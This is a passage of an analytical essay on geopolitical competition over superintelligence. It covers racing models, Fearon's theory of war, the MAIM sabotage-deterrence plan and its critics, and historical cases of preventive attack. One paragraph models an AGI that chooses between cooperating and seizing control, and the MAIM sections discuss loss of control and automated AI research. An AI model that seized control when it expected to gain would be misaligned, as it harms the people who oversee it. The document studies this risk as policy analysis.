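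All these models produce a single winner, and their results depend heavily on the size of the winner's lead. If spying or imitation raised the second country's payoff in RAND's example from 2 to 6, the gain from racing would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and the countries would be in a trust dilemma even at a shared cost of 1. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second could even be better, because a follower can learn from the leader's efforts. A race also might not end with the first success. Roussel and colleagues point out that the loser could still build its own ASI, and a misaligned one might still cause a catastrophe. ikaxas notes that if this were likely enough, mutual restraint would become the only stable outcome, because letting a careful rival win would be safer than building a second system.

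Finally, the models treat each state as one person with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues mention American presidents, who face an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a long-term gain. Firms have their own reasons to hurry, but Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct them. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power also applies. The officials or executives who controlled an ASI might gain enormously even if their country lost its democracy, so they could face a prisoner's dilemma while the country as a whole faced a trust dilemma.

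A model can also treat the AI as a player. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people choose whether to trust an AGI or act against it first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AGI expects to do worse by seizing control than by staying peaceful, trust and cooperation are a stable outcome. If it expects to do better, people who realise this will try to shut it down first. Rendall and colleagues describe the same situation as a security dilemma in which both sides might have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. The models of competing states reduce the contest between people and AI to a fixed probability that the winner's system turns out badly.

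## Strategic analysis of preventive attack and deterrence

A state that fears a rival's AI project can try to stop it with anything from hacking to missile strikes on data centres. Whether it would do so depends on what its leaders expect AI to do for the rival, whether an attack would work, and how the rival would respond. Covert sabotage is fairly plausible because it takes few resources and is hard to trace. An open strike on a nuclear power makes sense only to leaders who think the rival's AI would be worse than the war they might start.

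### Why rational states fight

War is costly, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to. Suppose a leader and a laggard dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from fighting (0.5 × 100 − 10), so both prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. More generally, if the leader would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*₁ and *c*₂ as shares of the prize, both prefer peace when

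*p* − *c*₁ < leader's share < *p* + *c*₂

Fearon finds only two mechanisms that can stop rational states from settling within this range. One is private information about their own strength and resolve, which states have reasons to misrepresent. With AI, a government might understate what its unreleased systems can do to avoid sabotage, or overstate it to win concessions, so rivals have little reason to believe what it says. A laggard that has planted malicious code in the leader's data centres can't prove it without helping the leader remove it. Either side could therefore overestimate what it will get by standing firm.

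The other mechanism is that states may be unable to make a credible promise. Suppose the prize of 100 arrives as 10 a year for ten years, and the leader's AI project will raise its chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 per cent after the first year. If the laggard fights now, it expects 40 (0.5 × 100, minus the 10 that each side loses by fighting). If it waits, the leader could give it all 10 for the first year, but would then demand at least 71 of the remaining 90, because it could expect that much from a war (0.9 × 90 − 10). The laggard would get at most 29 in total (10 + 19). Both sides would prefer an even split for all ten years to a war now, but nothing would make the leader keep to the split once it was stronger. The laggard therefore attacks, even if it is content with the present division.

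The laggard might hold back if these invented numbers were different. If AI raised the leader's chance of winning only to 60 per cent, the laggard could get up to 56 by waiting. If each side lost 20 from war instead of 10, the laggard would get 30 by fighting and up to 39 by waiting, and losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than 20. A preventive war therefore requires a large, fast shift in power and losses that the attacker can bear. Sabotage involves much smaller losses, but it only postpones the shift, so the laggard would have to be able to repeat it.

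Burdette and Demelash reach a similar conclusion using a framework of variables that create pressure for preventive attack. They find, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, that the risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first state to develop and adopt it. They add that uncertainty could increase the pressure to attack, but could also make leaders unwilling to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

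*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to ASI and treats the commitment problem as the more serious, which seems right. Spies and inspectors can reduce uncertainty about what a rival has built, but they can't show what the rival will do once dominant, and they might confirm that dominance is coming. Dominance also looks impossible to share. Powell (2006) argues that such indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem rather than a third cause of war. Two rivals could avoid war by agreeing that neither will seek dominance, for instance, if each trusted the other to keep the agreement.

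### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for managing the temptation to attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and the expectation of sabotage deters them all from making one.

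They start from the claim that a rival's ASI is dangerous to other states whether or not its developers can control it. Developers who control it may be able to produce new weapons faster than anyone can respond, and dictate terms. If they lose control, the system threatens every country, including their allies. A government that cannot tell which will happen still has a reason to intervene. This motive is broader than the one in Fearon's theory, where the lagging state fears only what a stronger rival will choose to do.

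"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Its example is 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would complete a decade of development in a year. The paper argues that a recursion at full speed would by default end in loss of control, because today's safeguards are unreliable and developers could not safely rehearse its later stages.

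They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading training runs, making chips fail more often, stealing the files that contain a trained model |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centres or nearby power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
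| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary because large AI projects are so vulnerable to the lower steps of escalation. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

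Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. They think states should make clear which projects would provoke them and how they would respond. States should also build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, and AI inspectors might one day check compliance without revealing secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues see the stand-off as a way to gain time for better verification, and don't want it to last for decades.

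*Superintelligence Strategy* both predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that they do. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation and breaks the prediction into three claims. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential attacker.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI | 70% |
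| If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent for the whole prediction. The result is one analyst's judgement, and raising or lowering every estimate by ten points would change it to 39 or 15 per cent. The same estimates give a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Attempted deterrence is most likely to end in war in this case, though war would not be certain.

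### Would ASI bring dominance?

China would fear an American ASI only if it expected the gap between the two countries to become large. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap would become large. They argue that progress might stay gradual, that China was only about six months behind when they wrote, and that it could steal the leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country that automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Theft might not close the gap, because China has fewer chips on which to run a stolen model, as Delaney notes.

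Chinese leaders might not expect such a gap, even if it is coming. Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which the spread and use of AI matter as much as the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that Chinese security analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones, and that spies and military hackers prepare against rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. Their argument is persuasive about preparation, but political leaders would have to order a strike.

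### AI and nuclear deterrence

Even a very large lead in AI might not let the United States dominate China as long as China could destroy American cities. RAND (2018) warned that advances in computing could undermine several conditions on which the nuclear balance depends. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI might make the ocean "transparent" by revealing where submarines are, locate mobile launchers on land, or make missile defence effective enough to stop retaliation. They distinguish these capabilities from others, such as crippling cyberattacks on power grids, that could give a state great superiority without removing its rival's nuclear deterrent.

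In the Kreps and colleagues volume, Fearon argues in detail that deterrence would not be lost. To strike first without suffering retaliation, a state would have to find and destroy all its enemy's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. However good the analysis, thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, at least one would still survive 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^100). The defender could reduce the attacker's chances by using decoys or moving its weapons. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where submarine hunters could not reach them.

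Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely. The retaliating state could overwhelm it with decoys, or use hypersonic missiles and orbital weapons that change course unpredictably. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities in advance or send underwater drones into ports. Concern about American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

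An attack on command systems is different because a single flaw could disable many weapons at once, so the calculation for independent targets doesn't apply. Fearon replies that states already keep much of this equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more strictly. They could also protect radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The effect of a cyberattack on the links would be temporary, so the attacker would need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its enemy recovered. Fearon admits to having no good response to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail officials, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that case.

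The argument is strong because the attacker needs near certainty, while the defender needs only a few surviving weapons. Its main weakness is that countermeasures take time, and a sudden advance in AI might not leave enough time for them. But the attacker would face delays too. Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design is useless until someone has built factories to produce it and trained a military to use it.

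AI is more likely to weaken confidence in nuclear deterrence than to end deterrence altogether, but weaker confidence is itself dangerous. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the other side's forces stayed as they are now. The other side would then take countermeasures, and the resulting arms race could be risky and expensive. Fearon still thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first.

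### The limits of first-mover advantage

Nuclear weapons limit what a state can gain from being stronger in other ways. Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore hold out against a much stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy, but no amount of AI-driven growth elsewhere would make it safe to invade.

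Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the case for scepticism to conventional war. A sensible opponent avoids being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that would have failed if the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have identified the best gamble, but that gamble could still have failed. Speed also has limits because opponents adapt, as both armies in Ukraine have done by using jamming and netting against drones. An army that relied on AGI would need a constant supply of new machines to replace those it lost. Battlefield victory might not bring political success, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

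An advantage in AI may also be brief. According to Lawfare, new weapons spread quickly even before the digital era, and AI is easier to copy. Fearon thinks better surveillance and targeting will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. Both sides might also be less willing to start a complicated operation if each feared that the other had hacked its equipment. The exception would be a state that could secure its own systems while disabling its enemy's, but Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic.

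Weisiger concludes that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely if leaders understand these limits. This is convincing for AI that makes armed forces smarter and faster, but less so for ASI that would also transform an economy over several years. Even then, China's nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. Weisiger, like Fearon, does not address loss of control, so their arguments weaken only one of the two motives for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that trusts its nuclear deterrent could still want to stop a rival from building an AI that might kill everyone.

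### Would a state attack?

If China did fear an American ASI, it would need to know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the difficulty of knowing this is MAIM's greatest weakness. Spies can track chips and data centres much more easily than new algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Many laboratories are also working at once, and a breakthrough could come before a rival understood what it was seeing.

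Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. In another, American spies miss a new kind of model and China gains an unassailable lead. Closer surveillance might not help, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

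Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to respond. MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but a doctrine that encourages states to act on uncertain evidence could make mistakes more frequent. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

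Even with good information, a state has to decide how much AI progress would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. AI capabilities grow in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a recursion as the red line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that this would leave almost no margin for error, and that any model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

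Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested where the limit lies. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed and only the American response would be uncertain. With AI research, a rival might not know whether anyone had crossed the line. Delaney argues more convincingly that a state can communicate its limits by starting with small attacks and escalating, which leaves time to negotiate.

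Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would not have to judge what a model could do. However, this line would prevent all advanced AI development, including useful systems, rather than only its most dangerous form.

Fear of escalation is the most important reason to doubt that China would go beyond covert action. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government that attacked because it feared losing its independence would risk nuclear retaliation against its cities.

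Critics also object that the victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because its purpose is to disable a project, not to punish the state behind it. They are right, and uncertainty about the culprit makes sabotage more attractive. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists three ways for a leading state to avert an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and offering rewards for restraint. Threats of punishment work poorly against attackers who expect to stay hidden.

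In December 2025, Delaney described physical attacks on civilian AI projects as far outside accepted conduct. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The bombing shows that governments may treat data centres as military targets. It is weak evidence that a state would start a war over AI, because the conflict had already begun.

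### Would an attack work?

Even a successful attack might not do enough damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that a company could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere or divide it among many sites. Abecassis adds that developers who discovered sabotage could go back to an earlier saved version of a model. MAIM is partly modelled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

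Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced systems still need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in enormous, heat-emitting buildings, and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. Developers could disperse or protect their computers, but this would take money and time away from research. Their claim is plausible while training remains concentrated, but becomes weaker if developers learn to train leading models across many small sites or with less computing power.

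In deterrence theory, "denial" means convincing an opponent that an action will fail, and "punishment" means making it regret the action even if it succeeds. Abecassis argues that sabotage can only delay an AI project, not stop it, and that a delay is unlikely to deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. To deter such a government, the attacker would have to threaten to punish it by hitting targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more likely to start a war.

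Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state that halts its project under threat loses much the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on. Suppose a project costs 10, success is worth 200, and sabotage would stop it nine times in ten. The expected gain from trying is still 10 (0.1 × 200 − 10), so the threat of sabotage alone may not deter the state. The expected gain falls if the attempt also risks war or loss of control.

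In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to build ASI. Gradually increasing sabotage might persuade the state to avoid the riskiest methods, and would force it to spend heavily on protection. If it continued anyway, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions. This is easier to defend than the original claim that MAIM would prevent bids for dominance. But a government would also want clear evidence of hostile intentions before escalating.

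The American response would depend on politics as much as on damage. Delaney expects the public to care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and thinks a settlement would be easier if China offered to limit its own AI work. If China kept developing AI while attacking American projects, the United States would be more likely to escalate. American leaders might also refuse to back down for fear of looking weak, or assume that China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" were followed by little action.

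### Would MAIM make the world safer?

People who accept Delaney's 25 per cent could still disagree strongly about whether MAIM is a good idea. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown that gives researchers more time to make AI safe, and an American race to ASI without interference. Someone who thinks ASI will almost certainly escape control without a long pause might accept some risk of war to obtain one, while someone who expects safety research to succeed anyway, or who fears nuclear winter most, would not.

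The choice affects seemingly technical decisions, such as how secure the United States should make its laboratories. If sabotage usefully slows AI development, they should not be too secure, because a rival that can't hack them may decide to bomb them. If sabotage is mainly a danger, they should have the best protection available.

Mazarr takes the second view. In the Cold War, deterrence worked because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this because it requires both sides to stay ready to attack. Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", both governments would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and protect their computers. This plan rests on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment when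 one side could seize control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also makes resilience central to preventing conflict.

Resilience would probably reduce the danger of war, because an attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting. But a data centre that a rival can't disable would also be harder to stop if its owners were about to lose control of an AI system, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their projects vulnerable. The choice between resilience and vulnerability depends mainly on whether reckless development or a mistaken attack is more likely.

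### Taiwan

Taiwan was a likely cause of war between the United States and China long before anyone linked it to ASI. Its factories now make most of the world's advanced AI chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to uranium in the nuclear age. The island is therefore also a source of the power for which the two governments are competing.

Fearon's 1995 theory explains why this makes compromise harder. A state that gives up something of strategic value weakens its position in the next dispute, and its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit the advantage. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 because it feared further demands. If chips determine who leads in AI, control of Taiwan would likewise affect every later negotiation between the two powers.

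If China conquered Taiwan, it might not gain working chip factories, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. But it could still benefit if losing the factories hurt American AI projects more than its own. Chinese companies can buy chips made in Taiwan, and a war would cut off both China and the United States. Export controls could therefore increase China's incentive to attack, because they reduce its access to these chips and leave it with less to lose.

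Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more AI chips in the United States to reduce this risk. New factories would protect American supplies, but they could also weaken deterrence if China concluded that the United States no longer had much reason to defend Taiwan. While the factories were under construction, Chinese leaders might think they had only a short time left to disrupt American AI. This is the same pressure that leads to preventive war in Fearon's theory, though nobody has shown that chips weigh heavily in Beijing's decisions about Taiwan.

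An attack or blockade that closed Taiwan's chip plants would also slow American AI without a strike on American soil, which might answer Mazarr's objection that China can't destroy hundreds of targets in the United States. But it would go beyond limited sabotage because it could start a war with the United States, which deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan. If governments adopted Abecassis's earlier red line, at chip production, much of the activity they would have to monitor would be in Taiwan, whose status they dispute.

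A war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI could spread to AI projects. Delaney thinks attacks on data centres in the United States would seem much less outlandish once the country was at war with China. First-mover advantage is also less limited here than elsewhere, because Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so a state could gain from better AI without having to defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon mentions that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an invasion. The United States could reduce the danger by dispersing and hiding those forces, but only if it did so before China gained the advantage.

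## The historical record of great-power war and arms races

Great powers have fought one another dozens of times in the past five centuries, so analysts can estimate the risk of war by starting from its historical frequency and adjusting it. Nobody has yet built ASI, so estimates of the risk of losing control of it have to start from an argument about how future systems will behave. The estimates for war are easier to check but not necessarily more accurate, because a race for ASI could change how often states fight.

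A year without catastrophe is also weaker evidence of low risk for AI than for great-power war. Rival great powers could have gone to war in any year since 1945, so each year that they did not is slight evidence that the risk is low. Until very recently, no AI system could have escaped control on a large scale, so the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence about what more capable systems will do.

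### How often great powers have fought

The political scientist Jack Levy compiled the standard list of these wars. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy 1994) defines a great power as a state that has strong armed forces, can use them beyond its borders, and is recognized by other states as a great power. A war must average at least 1,000 battle deaths a year to count. Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reproduces the list up to 1975. It contains 119 wars in which a great power fought, 64 of them between great powers. The last of the 64 is the Korean War of 1950–53, which qualifies because Levy counts China as a great power from 1949.

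| Start of war | Wars between great powers | Average battle deaths per war |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | 26 | 34,000 |
| 1600–1699 | 17 | 225,000 |
| 1700–1799 | 10 | 349,000 |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 464,000 |
| 1900–1975 | 5 | 4.3 million |

The averages, calculated from the list, cover only the great powers' own forces, and the table omits one war that began in 1495. Levy concluded in *War in the Modern Great Power System* that great-power wars had become rarer but more serious. The decline began centuries before nuclear weapons existed, so nuclear deterrence can't be the whole explanation for the peace since 1953. Goldstein suggested that a new era may have begun around 1945, with even fewer great-power wars, each shorter and more severe.

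Goldstein also found that wars peaked about every fifty years, near the end of each of nine successive economic upswings. The Second World War then broke the pattern by coming at the start of an upswing. With so few large wars to study, even a pattern that has held for centuries may not hold for the next war.

### Trend or luck

Some scholars credit nuclear weapons, trade or changed ideas for the "long peace" since 1945, while others think it could be chance. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested for chance using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The wars' sizes fit a power law, a distribution in which most wars are small and a few are enormous. The largest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. Clauset kept the wars' starting dates but repeatedly reassigned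 their sizes at random, as if the risk of a large war had never changed. Under that assumption, there was a 62 per cent chance of a stretch at least as long and as quiet as 1940 to 2003. The present pattern would have to last about another century to be distinguishable from luck. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent in any 100 years.

However, the 62 per cent is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. For someone who expected nuclear weapons to bring a change after 1945, the relevant figure is the chance of a quiet stretch in that particular period. Clauset's 24 large wars in 181 years imply about 8.5 between 1940 and 2003, and at a constant rate the chance of five or fewer is roughly 15 per cent. That makes luck a less plausible explanation, but still a possible one. Clauset does not rule out a modest real change, and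 told Nautilus that the broader evidence seems consistent with one.

People have mistaken a lucky stretch of peace for a trend before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, quotes a Victorian author who called nearly forty years of peace "unparalleled" after the Crimean War had ended them. It also cites Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who argue that large wars are so far apart that a few peaceful decades have no statistical significance. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller took a similar view in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, which advises waiting 150 years after the last major war before concluding that war is in decline.

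Researchers who search the data for a date of change tend to find one. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports an earlier estimate that the pattern of battle deaths changed around 1950. *Pi-Change* (2026) found breaks at 1913 and 1946 in a record that includes civil wars. Its method favoured dates near the start of each world war, so it was likely to find breaks near those dates, although the second fell seven years after the 1939 date it had been given.

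Most of these tests cover all wars between states. For great-power wars, the answer depends on the size of the war. On Levy's list, ten great-power wars began between 1800 and 1953, about one every 15 years. Had that rate continued, the chance of none in the 73 years since would be under 1 per cent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a decline, because the period was chosen for having no such wars. But only five wars in the 451 years to 1945 killed more than a million of the great powers' soldiers, and at that rate the chance of none in the 81 years since is about 41 per cent. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that great-power wars in general have become rarer, but poor evidence that the largest have, and the largest matter most in a comparison with loss of control.

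### Eighty years without nuclear war

There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. This record is evidence against high yearly rates of nuclear war, but it barely helps analysts distinguish between low ones. Even a yearly rate of 3.6 per cent, about fifteen times the rate implied by the nuclear specialists' median forecast, would have left a one in twenty chance of no nuclear war over that period.

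A common way to get a single number is Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years:

yearly risk = (0 + 1) / (81 + 2) ≈ 1.2%

Laplace's rule assumes that, before any evidence, every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Another, equally reasonable starting assumption gives 0.6 per cent. ASI has no track record, so Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe in the first year, a figure that comes entirely from the starting assumption.

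Near misses give some information about the risk of nuclear war, but historians can't observe how likely each one was to end in war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, leaders on both sides feared that war was close, and in September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. If there had been ten such episodes, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the average risk would have been about 0.12 per cent a year. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it would have been about 1.3 per cent a year.

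The next 80 years may also differ from the last 80. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with "more usable" tactical weapons. A rate based mainly on a rivalry between two superpowers could be too low for a rivalry among three.

### Decisions about preventive attack

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects to decline steeply. Rising states do better to wait. The leading example is Germany in 1914, which had a formidable army but feared that Russia, with its larger population and growing industry, would soon overtake it. The American or Chinese government might reason the same way if it expected the other to build artificial superintelligence first.

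The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and knew it was temporary. American officials feared that a Soviet bomb would cancel out their own, leave western Europe exposed to a larger Soviet army, and eventually allow a surprise attack on American cities. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, suggested that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's nuclear programme early. President Truman's advisers considered preventive war and rejected it in the strategy paper NSC-68 in April 1950. They doubted that atomic bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender, and thought that its forces could still overrun most of Eurasia and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether the country had a duty to start a war while it still had the advantage, but his government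 formally ruled this out the following year.

Poor intelligence would also have made an attack hard to time. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

China's nuclear programme similarly alarmed President Kennedy, who feared that a bomb would make China's government more aggressive and weaken American influence in Asia. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help to stop the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much, and that an attack would only delay the programme while doing serious political damage. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson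 and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its bomb a month later. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed these debates from declassified papers, found that American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb. China used enriched uranium, so a strike on the suspected plutonium plant would have missed the source of the first bomb.

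Israel did attack in a comparable situation, destroying Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed the reactor would supply plutonium for Iraqi bombs, and he thought time was short because bombing it once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He also faced an election that month and doubted that his opponents would act. However, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the attack turned a drifting programme into a determined, secret one based on enriching uranium.

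Israel and the United States feared a rival's future strength in all three cases, so that fear can't explain why they decided differently. Israel had a single exposed target, and Iraq was already fighting Iran and could not retaliate on a similar scale. The United States had uncertain targets and, in the Soviet case, faced the likely loss of western Europe. No state has yet launched a preventive attack on the weapons programme of a nuclear-armed rival. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran, like Iraq, did not have nuclear weapons. AI data centres are as visible as Osirak was, but the leading ones belong to companies in nuclear-armed states.

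The Cuban missile crisis is the main reason not to rely too heavily on this record. Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as a case in which the United States risked nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. They think a similar gamble over AI would be most likely if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves.

Copeland's theory also has critics. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow used a dataset of wars since 1648 and found no support for theories based on power transitions or the balance of power. In his data, great powers and rising states fought much more often for standing than for security. This may not refute Copeland, because he was explaining only the largest wars and because leaders' motives are hard to classify. But if Lebow is right, a government might fight over a rival's AI lead because it felt humiliated, even if it didn't expect the lead to threaten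 its survival.

### Races based on mistakes

States have also raced against rivals that were much further behind than they thought, and a race can continue after the fear that started it has gone. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, but the Allies only found convincing evidence of this in Strasbourg in November 1944. Work at Los Alamos continued, and the government now had another use for the weapon, against Japan. Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience.

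Secrecy did not protect the American lead in nuclear weapons for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite intense security. Ord concludes that an AI developer shouldn't leave safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for that work.

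In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production, and some intelligence estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had at most about 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, but the Kennedy administration continued a large expansion of its missile force. Khrushchev probably sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for this disadvantage, so the false belief in a Soviet lead contributed indirectly to the Cuban missile crisis.

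Rendall and colleagues compare technology firms' warnings about China with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The parallel is plausible, but it doesn't show that the current warnings are false.

### Why restraint failed

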